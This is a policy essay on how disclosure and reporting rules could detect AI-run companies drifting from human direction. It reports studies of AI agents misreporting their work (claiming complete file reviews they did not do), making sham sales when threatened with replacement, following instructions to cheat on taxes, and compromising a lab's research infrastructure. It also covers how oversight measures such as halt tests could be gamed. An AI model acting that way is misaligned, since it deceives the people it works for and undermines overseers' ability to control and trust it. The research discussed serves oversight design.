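AI laboratories worry about the theft of model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. BIS planned to ask who held each model's weights and how the holders protected them, and the answers would have been useful to spies.

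Data center operators worry about sabotage. In 2013 attackers shot 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, causing more than $15 million in damage. A public file on a data center's power lines and backup generators would make such an attack easier to plan. There is less reason to hide the location of a large site, because the site is visible from the air.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. In a lawsuit against California, xAI argued that its training data sets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The freight broker's secret is simpler. It needs to hide its prices, because a competitor who could read its contracts could offer every customer a slightly better deal.

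Secrecy may also make reports more candid. The US aviation regulator set up a program in 1975 for pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. NASA took over collecting the reports a year later because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. A laboratory might likewise describe a near miss in more detail if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers could not read the report. But a promise of secrecy would not help the drifted broker's director, who, unlike the pilots, had never noticed what went wrong.

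### The EU ruling on ownership registers

The European Union has already had to weigh public disclosure against personal privacy. A 2015 directive required member states to keep registers of companies' beneficial owners, but members of the public had to show a "legitimate interest" to see them. A 2018 amendment removed that condition. An owner identified as WM and the company Sovim then challenged Luxembourg's register, arguing in part that revealing an owner's wealth and address could lead to kidnapping.

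The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down general public access to ownership data on November 22, 2022. Such access interfered with owners' rights more than was strictly necessary, according to the court's press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022). The judges were concerned that an unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances, but they accepted that journalists and civil society groups that fight money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data.

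Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026), a brief by an anti-corruption group, says the kidnapping argument is overstated. Registers do not list anyone's net worth, and owners can usually give a work address. These facts address the concern about home addresses better than the concern about wealth, because a criminal can guess that the sole owner of a large company is rich.

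At least eight countries closed their registers to the public immediately after the ruling, including to the journalists whose interest the court had recognized. Fourteen formally kept theirs open, but many users had to identify themselves, pay fees or download records one at a time.

A new directive brought back the legitimate-interest test, with common rules on who meets it, but many governments have been slow to apply them. Abbott Pugh (2026) reports in *Two months on* that on September 25, 2026, the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 member states that had missed deadlines for the access rules or failed to report their changes.

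Estonia, one of the 18, still lets anyone search its register by a person's name, which can reveal that two apparently unrelated companies have the same owner. According to *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* (Teige, 2026), the new rules could let an owner learn that a journalist had looked at her records, but not which journalist. At the drifted freight broker, the agents would probably read any such notice before the director did.

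### What outsiders find in open records

In 2018 the Czech branch of Transparency International used Slovakia's public register to discover that the Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, was the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company. Czech officials worked under Babiš, so a register that only officials could read might not have exposed the conflict of interest.

Luxembourg opened its register in 2019, and journalists later used it for an investigation called OpenLux. They found that 2020 was the first year in which more companies were deleted than created in Luxembourg. Transparency International EU cites this as evidence of how secretive the country's financial sector had been. Some owners may well have left to avoid being named, but the Covid pandemic also gave companies other reasons to close that year.

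Outsiders can also find errors in the records themselves, as Global Witness did in the British register.

Confidential warnings are easy to ignore. The SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business before it collapsed in 2008, several of them from the analyst Harry Markopolos, but failed to uncover the largest Ponzi scheme in history. Investors could not see the complaints, so they did not know to ask the SEC about them.

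Confidential records are also easier to lose. If FinCEN deletes Americans' ownership data, no outsider will have a copy, whereas journalists and researchers can keep copies of a public register.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best-studied American test of public disclosure is the Toxics Release Inventory. In 1986 Congress required certain factories to report the toxic chemicals they release each year, and told the Environmental Protection Agency to publish the figures in this inventory. The first figures, in 1989, covered 22,000 facilities and about 6 billion pounds of chemicals, according to Beierle's *Environmental Information Disclosure*.

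Reported releases then fell by 43 percent between 1988 and 1999. *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* found little sign that the public had caused the decline, though it notes that policymakers judged the inventory a great success. The first release of data had no significant effect on house prices, whereas homes near a factory should have lost value if people had learned that it was dirtier than they thought. Later declines in releases appeared unrelated to local conditions that might lead to public activism.

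Investors may have paid more attention than home buyers. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* describes earlier studies in which the shares of dirty companies performed unusually badly. That would give managers a reason to cut releases even if their neighbors never read the data.

It is also hard to tell how much of the decline was caused by disclosure. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* points out that data exist only for facilities that had to report, so nobody knows what would have happened without the inventory. Factories might have cut releases anyway because of other rules or new equipment. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) add that companies estimated their releases in different ways and that the accuracy of the figures remained uncertain. Some of the decline could therefore have come from changes in how companies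 calculated their releases.

The inventory also measured pounds released instead of the risk to health, so a factory could improve its total by releasing much less of a mild chemical and slightly more of a very dangerous one. *Information Disclosure Policy* found that when state governments selected and circulated the data for factories in their states, the pounds released fell but the risk to health hardly changed. A public count of a company's AI agents could fail in the same way, because the company could run half as many agents and give each one more authority.

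### What the First Amendment allows

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish something regulates the company's speech, and a court may strike the law down. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards for judging such laws.

| Standard | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
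| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

Courts used to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to most factual disclosures by businesses. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision about notices in pregnancy centers, companies have had more success arguing that a disclosure is too controversial for that test. Some judges would limit the test to disclosures that correct misleading advertising.

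*X Corp. v. Bonta* shows how a state's reporting mandate can fail in court. A California law required large social media companies to report how their terms of service dealt with hate speech, extremism, misinformation and similar categories, and to provide statistics on the posts they flagged. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this probably violated the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The court applied strict scrutiny because the companies had to take positions on politically charged subjects. California settled in February 2025 and conceded that the reporting requirements were unconstitutional, according to Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025). In *California AG Abandons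 Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* (2025), the law professor Eric Goldman called the law "basically a smoldering wreck", though some other parts of it survived.

California has done better so far with its law on AI training data, which requires developers to publish a summary covering twelve topics, such as where the data came from and whether they include personal information. xAI sued to block the law, but Judge Jesus Bernal refused to do so on March 4, 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, but he applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports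 that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later.

A ruling on climate reports gives lawmakers more guidance. On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel considered two California laws and separated three kinds of disclosure, as the law firm WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains:

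- Companies can probably be made to publish emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. These are facts about the company that matter to investors, and the court credited studies in which such reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.
- The state probably cannot make them publish emissions from suppliers and customers, which depend on what other people do.
- It probably cannot make them publish assessments of their climate-related financial risk, which the court considered subjective.

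The ruling is preliminary, and the companies or the state could seek further review. If its distinctions hold, a law could probably require the freight broker to publish how many new suppliers it hired last year and how many of them a human approved first. It would be much harder to defend a requirement that the broker publish an opinion on whether its AI might escape human direction, or that it report how its truckers supervise their own software. California's rule that laboratories publish assessments of catastrophic risk could face a similar challenge, since those assessments also involve judgment.

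### Why confidential reports face a lower bar

A company that reports only to a regulator does not have to deliver the government's message to the public. Brown (2011) made this distinction for the D.C. Circuit in *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. Full Value, a hedge fund with more than $100 million in shares, refused to give the SEC its list of holdings because it feared that publication would raise the price of shares it was still buying. The SEC could keep the list confidential but needed to see it before deciding whether to.

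The court ruled against the fund. Because only the SEC would see the report, the court compared it to an income tax return and asked only whether the demand was a rational way to regulate. It also rejected the claim that the government was taking the fund's property, because a trade secret keeps its value when the recipient has to protect it. The court did not decide whether the SEC could publish the list over the fund's objection.

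A reporting rule can be unconstitutional even if the reports are confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities privately give the state the names of their major donors. The justices thought the requirement might discourage people from supporting unpopular causes, and the state had already posted almost 2,000 of the confidential forms online by mistake. Requiring a freight broker to report its suppliers raises little concern of that kind, but an advocacy group that used AI agents to handle donations would have a strong case for withholding its donors' names.

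### Which facts belong in which channel

For an AI-run organization, the choice should depend on who could use each fact and who could misuse it.

| Fact | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The responsible human, with a work address | Public | A reporter could notice one person answering for 400 companies |
| Kinds of decisions that agents make without approval | Public | Customers can decide whether to deal with the company |
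| Exact payment limits | Regulator and the company's bank | Fraudsters could send invoices just below the limit |
| Contracts, customers and activity logs | Regulator, on request | Competitors could use them |
| Security of model weights and flaws in unreleased models | Regulator only | Thieves and attackers could use them |
| Serious incidents | Regulator at once, with a public summary later | Other companies can learn from them |

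Payment limits show why disclosure needs both a public and a confidential channel. If a public register listed the drifted broker's $50,000 limit, a criminal could send the broker's agents an invoice for $49,000. The register could instead disclose that the agents pay new suppliers without asking a human, while only the regulator and the bank receive the exact limit.

Researchers and journalists could get access to some confidential records under a test like the EU's. They would have to agree not to publish prices or security details, but they could search across companies for patterns that officials had missed. The regulator should not automatically tell a company about each search, since the company's AI agents might read the notice.

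### Checking the regulator

An outside auditor could check whether a regulator reads the confidential reports it receives. The Justice Department's Inspector General did something similar for the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The regulator could also publish how many reports it received each year, how many it questioned and how many inspections followed.

A public list of filing numbers would make deletions visible. The regulator could also publish a hash of each filing so that an auditor could later detect changes to it. Neither measure would recover a deleted report, so a second agency should hold a copy.

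Publishing some confidential material later would let outsiders judge both the company and the regulator. Congress let the SEC delay publication of investment managers' holdings, which allows a fund to finish buying before others see its plans. A laboratory could similarly publish its test results after retiring a model, unless newer models had the same flaws. But delay makes information less useful. Fung and colleagues note that the Toxics Release Inventory published its factory figures for 2004 in April 2006. A family could have lived beside a plant for more than a year before seeing them.

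Some problems will be discovered only if a person reports them. Officials may fear punishment for revealing confidential files, so a confidentiality law should explicitly let them take ignored reports to an inspector general or a congressional committee. California protects certain laboratory employees who report serious dangers, but the freight broker has no employees. Protection should extend to contractors, bank staff and auditors, because a contractor may be the only person who has seen what the drifted broker's agents are paying for.

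## How filers escaped, and what changes when the filer is run by AI

Rules about who may read a report matter only if the company files a truthful one. The earlier cases include eight ways a regulator can end up without one.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Staying under a threshold | Schaeffler owned just under 3 percent of Continental, the level at which German law required a report |
| Splitting into units | TCI divided its CSX swaps among eight banks |
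| Moving jurisdiction | A foreign company can stop reporting its owners by moving its American business into a new US subsidiary |
| Naming a nominee | Money launderers deposited cash at TD Bank in accounts held by nominees |
| Changing legal form | Archegos held swaps, which it did not have to disclose publicly, instead of shares |
| Self-exemption | Foreign-funded groups told the Justice Department that they acted independently |
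| False filing that nobody checks | Kevin Brewer registered a British company in a government minister's name |
| Repeal of the duty | FinCEN exempted every US company from reporting its owners |

### Repeal and weak enforcement

Regulators lost the most reports through repeal. FinCEN's exemption removed over 99.9 percent of filers at once, while a criminal who uses a nominee hides one company at a time.

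The number of missing reports overstates the harm, since most would have come from honest businesses that no investigator would ever look up. Archegos did more visible financial harm, because nobody has traced a loss as large as its banks' to the end of ownership reporting. But such a loss would be hard to trace without the missing records, which investigators would use to do it.

Weak enforcement can make a legal duty ineffective, as it did for foreign agents before 2016. A larger test is under way at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, which lost 28,312 employees between January 2025 and March 2026, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *IRS staffing cuts will reduce revenues driving deficits higher*. Yale's Budget Lab estimates that the layoffs will save the government about $45 billion over ten years but cost it $643 billion in lost revenue, according to The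 Fiscal Times' *A Diminished IRS May Be Costing the US Billions* (2026). That forecast depends heavily on how much less taxpayers comply as audits decline, which nobody knows yet.

Treasury officials point to a 12 percent rise in enforcement revenue early in the 2026 fiscal year. But the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* explains that audits often take years, so some of that money probably came from work that began before the job cuts.

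### Tax returns and outside records

The IRS also has the best evidence on verification. Its *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023) estimates how accurately people report different kinds of income.

| Type of income | Who else reports it | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | The employer, which also withholds tax | 1 percent |
| Income such as interest and dividends | Usually the bank or company that pays it | 6 percent |
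| Income such as a sole proprietor's profit | Few others or nobody | 55 percent |

The share is the income people left out, minus any they overstated, divided by what they should have reported. So on average, people report about $45 of every $100 they earn in the last category. That category accounts for $179 billion of the $381 billion in individual income tax lost to underreporting in 2022, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*.

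The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains how the agency makes its estimates for individuals:

1. It audits a random sample of returns. The current rates come from returns for 2014 to 2016.
2. It adds an estimate of the income that its auditors missed.
3. It applies the resulting rates to the income people reported in later years, assuming that they have become neither more nor less honest.

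The latest estimates are for 2022, when taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion in federal taxes on time. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* says the next update is overdue. Even a new projection could not show whether the staff cuts have made people less honest unless the IRS based it on newer audits.

These comparisons don't come from an experiment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap between 1 and 55 percent. Wages are easier to add up than business profits, and people who want to hide income may prefer work that pays cash. But these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

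Outside reports also let officials check only the figures they cover. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) describes research on small American businesses whose card sales the IRS began to receive from third parties. The businesses reported higher expenses, so their taxable income barely changed. Similarly, if a bank reported the freight broker's payments, an official could check the amounts but not the purposes the agents gave for them.

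### Firms just below the line

Economists test whether companies avoid a threshold by counting those that report a size just below it and comparing that count with the number they would expect from the pattern among larger and smaller companies. They call an excess bunching.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found firms bunching just below €6 million in revenue in Spain, where a special tax unit with more auditors per company monitors firms above that level. Firms that bunched reduced their reported revenue by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000 on average. Their spending on wages and materials suggests that many were hiding sales rather than selling less. Bunching was strongest among firms such as heavy manufacturers and wholesalers, whose business customers keep records that auditors can compare with the firm's own. It was weaker among shops and restaurants, so extra auditors apparently worried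 firms most when the auditors had outside records to check.

An American case helps separate the fear of disclosure from the fear of audits. In 2004 the IRS began to require ordinary corporations with at least $10 million in assets to explain on a detailed form why their taxable income differed from the profit in their accounts. It also began auditing them much more often than slightly smaller ones. Corporations near the threshold responded by reporting about $500,000 less in assets, according to *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds* (DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari, 2025).

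Two years later the form became mandatory for S corporations, whose owners pay the tax on their profits, but these companies did not bunch. DeBacker and colleagues conclude that the ordinary corporations were mainly avoiding audits rather than the form.

More demanding disclosure rules can cause bunching too. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found bunching among listed US companies at several thresholds for disclosure and internal governance rules. They estimated the total compliance cost at 4.1 percent of the median company's market value, far more than one tax form is likely to cost.

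An AI-run company could stay below a threshold more precisely than one run by people. Its agents can track spending by the hour and move work to another account before the total reaches the limit. They might do this just because the director told them to keep costs down and filing costs money. No human would have planned it, so a rule like the one used against TCI would probably not apply.

### The price of getting caught

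In the simplest economic model of deterrence, breaking a rule pays if:

gain > chance of getting caught × cost if caught

Suppose a company can save $25,000 in tax by hiding income. If the tax agency catches it, the company must pay the $25,000 and an equal fine, for a total of $50,000.

| Chance of getting caught | Expected cost | Gain minus expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $2,500 | $22,500 |
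| 50 percent | $25,000 | $0 |
| 95 percent | $47,500 | –$22,500 |

Most people in rich countries don't cheat, although audits are so rare that this formula predicts they would. One reason is that third-party reports raise the chance of getting caught. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez also include the cost of hiding income, such as keeping a second set of books. AI agents could greatly reduce that cost.

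The formula assumes that whoever decides to cheat also suffers the penalty. In the drifted freight broker, the agents would decide what to file and the company would pay the fine. The agents could record the $50,000 fine as an administrative expense, and the director might never notice it in a business with $40 million in revenue. If a subsidiary with only $3,000 made the false filing, it could lose no more than that, and with a 5 percent chance of getting caught, its expected cost would fall to $150. The director, who knew nothing about the filing, would also escape any penalty for willful violations.

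Punishing the agents may not work either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that they do not value money or freedom by default. Designing them to value these things could set them against their owners or give them a reason to resist being shut down. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that punishing an agent after the fact has not been shown to change what it does next.

In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), most sanctioned agents offended again, after a median of one hour of game time. One agent, whose instructions told it to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so this is mostly evidence about that agent. It does suggest that instructions can affect an agent's behavior more than punishment does.

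A penalty can still influence the humans in charge. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding people liable deters nothing if they had no practical way to prevent the harm. The freight broker's director, however, could have prevented much of the drift by reading contracts. Suppose this would take $30,000 worth of her time each year, and she faced a $50,000 personal fine for signing a report she had not checked. If she had a 5 percent chance of being caught, her expected fine would be only $2,500.

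To make supervision worth her time, the law would have to raise the fine to $600,000 or the chance of getting caught to 60 percent. Better detection is fairer, because a $600,000 fine could ruin someone for an honest lapse. The tax figures suggest that outside records are the most effective way to improve detection.

### AI agents as filers

AI makes several of the methods in the first table cheaper. Agents can prepare the papers for fifty companies almost as easily as for one, split a budget among the companies and write a plausible business description for each. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that people cannot easily change their bodies or social ties to escape a sanction, and that AI agents lack this "identity friction". Nominees would stay relatively expensive wherever the law requires a face check.

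Agents can also file misleading reports when nobody wants them to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, without pressuring them to lie. In 67.9 percent of attempts, the agents did not open every file. In 80.4 percent of these incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have read everything or failed to mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file.

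An agent that reviewed the freight broker's contracts for an annual filing could make the same mistake, and the director would then sign a false statement in good faith. Newer models may do better.

Pressure to meet a target can produce something closer to fraud. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a study by researchers at Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, had AI agents run coffee companies in a simulated market. The researchers saw no misconduct when the agents were just maximizing profit. They then gave two competing companies a hard revenue target and threatened to replace any agent that missed it. When GPT-6 Astra ran both companies, they made sham sales to each other in all three trials. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part when given the same target.

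A warning that an outside auditor would review every transaction stopped the sham sales in all three trials, and Astra's revenue fell by half. This is encouraging for regulators, but a sentence that called such sales fraud and prohibited them worked just as well, so the agents may have been following an instruction rather than weighing the risk of getting caught. Three trials are too few to determine which.

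People may also ask for dishonesty more readily when they can leave the details to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people earned more for reporting higher dice rolls. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only about 15 percent chose full accuracy when they delegated the reporting by setting a goal between accuracy and profit. In a separate tax game, AI agents obeyed about 60 percent of instructions to cheat fully, while humans obeyed roughly 25 to 40 percent across the tax and dice games.

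The AI models in those games are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. The finding about people is more lasting. A director who tells her agents to "keep reporting costs down" could get a false form without asking for one.

AI also reduces the work of checking filings. The IRS already uses machine learning in its research on finding underreported tax, according to Johnson, and its leaders say technology will make up for the lost staff. Software could compare every contract the freight broker reported with its contractors' records, while a human auditor might have time for thirty.

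But the software needs those outside records, because AI agents are good at producing plausible paperwork. Someone also has to act on the results, which TD Bank failed to do.

### The cost to honest small firms

Critics of heavier reporting duties reply that the burden falls mainly on honest small firms. A launderer can invent an answer in a minute, while an honest owner reads the instructions and may pay a lawyer. A fixed cost also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. FinCEN estimates that an average first ownership report costs about $670, which is 0.67 percent of revenue for a business that takes in $100,000 a year but less than 0.002 percent for the freight broker.

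The American bunching study gives the critics some support. DeBacker and colleagues found no sign that corporations just under the $10 million threshold took more aggressive tax positions, so many were probably avoiding the trouble of an audit and had little to hide. But Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that Spain would gain overall by monitoring smaller firms more closely. That includes the extra tax those firms would pay. Reports about AI agents would raise no tax, so their benefits would have to come from preventing harm, which is much harder to measure.

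The critics' objection is strongest against long forms that every company must complete. It is weaker against third-party reports, because a bank or cloud provider already has much of the information, although it may pass the cost of reporting on to customers. AI could make filing cheap for companies whose agents keep good records, but that wouldn't help a small firm without agents.

A spending threshold would spare such firms, but some companies would keep their agents' spending just below it. Regulators could reduce this by increasing a company's duties in small steps as its agents' spending grows, so that it would gain little by staying just below any one step.

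## Which disclosures would best reveal a loss of human direction

A company can file on time, in full and truthfully and still tell a regulator nothing about drift. A disclosure helps to detect drift to the extent that it passes two tests:

- Its content would differ between the well-supervised freight broker and the drifted one.
- Someone other than the filer can check it.

Outside checks matter because people misreport much less of their income when someone else reports it too. The table applies both tests to the nine regimes but ignores the thresholds that would exempt the broker from most of them.

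| Regime | Would the content differ? | Can an outsider check it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company ownership | No | Partly | Both versions name the director, and an identity check confirms only that she exists |
| Schedule 13D | No | Partly | The director has not signed her control over to anyone in either version |
| Foreign agents | Slightly | Rarely | The drifted broker might miss a registration, but the proof is usually in private conversations |
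| Training runs and clusters | No | Partly | Neither version trains models; cloud or power records could check a laboratory's totals |
| AI used inside laboratories | Slightly | Rarely | Summaries cover only catastrophic risk, and Illinois audits start in 2028 |
| Cloud customers | Slightly | Yes | Each provider measures computing itself but sees only its own share |
| Electricity | No | Yes | The utility has its own meter, but the broker's use disappears into the data centers' bills |
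| AI registries | No | Partly | Officials can examine a listed product, but the entry does not cover how the broker supervises it |
| Trading data | No | Yes | Two firms report most steps of an order, but neither reports who approved it |

None of the nine disclosures does well on both tests. Outsiders are best able to check quantities such as electricity and orders, but these may not change when a director stops reading contracts. The attention she pays would change, but often only she and her agents can observe it.

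### False alarms

Even a disclosure that passed both tests would produce mostly false alarms if drift is rare, as in the cloud provider example. Suppose 100,000 companies file reports and 1 in 1,000 has drifted. Suppose also that a warning signal, such as a sharp fall in the share of new suppliers that a human approved, flags 80 percent of the drifted companies and 5 percent of the others.

| | Drifted | Not drifted | Share that has drifted |
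|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1 percent |
| Flagged by one signal | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6 percent |
| Flagged by two independent signals | 64 | About 250 | About 20 percent |

At 20 percent, a flag could justify a visit instead of just a phone call, but requiring two signals misses 36 of the 100 drifted companies instead of 20.

The results depend heavily on how common drift is, which nobody has measured. If 1 company in 10 had drifted, about 64 percent of the companies flagged by a single signal would be ones that had drifted. Regulators could get closer to that accuracy by searching only companies whose agents control a lot of money.

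The rise to 20 percent also depends on the two signals having independent errors. Suppose a regulator compares the freight broker's activity log with its register entry, and the same agents wrote both. If they mistake an old supplier for a new one in the log, they will probably repeat the mistake in the entry. If half of the companies wrongly flagged from the log are also wrongly flagged from the entry, only about 2.5 percent of the companies with two flags will have drifted. Shared mistakes can hide drift too, since agents that leave a contractor out of the log may also leave it out of the entry.

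Having a different AI model write the entry would help only a little if it worked from the same log. The bank's payment records are more independent, because the bank creates them without using the log.

### Five facts that no regime collects

The disclosures most likely to reveal drift would cover facts that none of the nine regimes collects.

| Fact | Who could check it | How a company could game it |
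|---|---|---|
| Who can halt the AI, and when they last tested this | The bank and cloud providers, whose records should show activity stopping | Test at a quiet hour, or halt only some of the agents |
| The share of AI decisions that a human reviewed, and the share reversed | An auditor who asks the reviewer to explain a sample | Approve in bulk and reverse a few trivial decisions |
| Who controls the payment credentials | The bank, if people and agents have separate logins | Give the agents the director's login |
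| Which AI models run the company | The models' suppliers, from their bills | Run freely downloadable models on rented chips |
| Changes to the AI's standing instructions | An auditor who compares dated copies that an outsider holds | Keep the official instructions vague and let agents instruct each other |

The closest existing proposals concern AI laboratories. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that laboratories track what AI is allowed to do without approval, how it contributes to high-stakes decisions and how many defects human reviewers miss. It also warns that researchers may understate AI's role in decisions in order to protect their own reputations.

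Some laboratories already publish related figures voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the use of computing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports requiring companies to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself.

OpenAI also describes a real shutdown on July 20, 2026, when it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. One type of training fell sharply, so an outsider with the computing records could have confirmed the shutdown. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra models further. Their computing use fell by 59 percent the following week, but other models used about 85 percent of the computing this freed. A halt test at the freight broker should therefore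 cover all three cloud providers, because work stopped at one might move to another.

Human approval can mean very little, so the share of decisions that a human reviewed may not reveal a loss of human direction, even though it seems like the most direct measure. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless, reports that Anthropic found users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97 percent of permission requests. Human review caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89 percent.

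Experts also tend to follow an agent's advice. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an agent that favored one option, and they chose that option 86 percent of the time. Their own judgment cannot explain such high agreement, because the agent's preferred option was assigned at random.

A low review rate can mislead too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for problems. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025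 while success on the hardest tasks doubled. A falling reversal rate may therefore mean that the agents have improved.

Asking reviewers to explain what they approved would reveal more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for AI laboratories. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to stop developing it until they could.

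If staff would fail 10 percent of such audits, 22 audits would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a trial with no failures could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audits were ineffective. At the freight broker, an auditor could ask the director about ten new suppliers. She would have approved each of them herself if the broker were well supervised, but would not recognize some of the names if it had drifted from her direction.

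A human supervisor might pass a test of her ability to oversee AI one year and fail it the next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI weakens the skills people need to supervise it.

The list of models would barely differ between the two versions of the broker. It would mainly help after an incident, when a regulator needed to find every company using a faulty model. A record of changed instructions would show that the director in the drifted version had raised the payment limit twice. But she never changed her order to keep the business growing, so the record would also need to include the instructions agents write for each other.

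### Four views on where to start

Some researchers would start with computing, because officials can count it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI developers log each workload's chip-hours and purpose, then publish how they divide their computing between research, customers and other uses. Dean and Larsen concede that companies under pressure could defeat the basic version, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

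A similar breakdown of computing use would distinguish the two freight brokers, because one uses all its computing for freight work and the other uses less than half. The cloud providers could confirm each broker's total computing use, but not the stated purpose of each job.

Computing has become a less reliable guide to what AI can do, as Anthropic's training figures showed. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could once roughly predict a new model's abilities from the resources its developer put into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The paper cites growing evidence that this period is ending. The case for starting with computing would be stronger if inspectors found that unexplained computing use usually rises before other signs of drift appear.

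*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating large AI companies rather than particular models or uses. Its sample rule covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Spending changes more slowly than technology, and regulators would not have to decide whether each update creates a new model. A rule for the whole company could also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as poor protection of secret algorithms.

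Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries. They answer that the law already has tests for common control, and that so few companies work at this scale that evasion would be obvious. They are more concerned that dangerous abilities could spread to smaller developers outside the rule.

Their proposal would not cover the freight broker, and they warn against regulating every use of AI. They argue that a 2025 Texas bill might have required a small business to write a risk assessment to advertise a job on social media. Still, their approach suits drift, because drift is a property of the whole company. A regular company-wide report could show higher payment limits, new agents and unfamiliar contractors together, even if each change looked minor alone. The argument for company-wide reports would be stronger if most confirmed cases of drift involved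 several small changes across a company.

Other researchers would track agents and their actions. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes logs that would cover interactions between agents and the delayed effects of their actions, though these logs could threaten privacy and concentrate power. *Governing AI Agents* notes that developers can design agents to record their own activity automatically, but that agents work too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

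One solution would be to record only actions that are hard to undo. In Anthropic's study of almost a million agent actions, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. The share would probably be higher at a freight broker, because nearly half the actions in the study were software engineering, and a signed contract is harder to undo than a code change.

Tracking actions comes closest to passing both tests for the freight broker, because a record can include who approved a contract and the contractor can confirm its terms. It is also the most intrusive approach, and would be justified only if companies that had drifted from human direction left patterns in these records that well-supervised ones did not.

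Some people doubt that more disclosure will help. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider reviewed evidence on disclosures to consumers, borrowers and patients. They concluded that these disclosures fail to inform people or improve their decisions, and often harm those they are supposed to help. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed".

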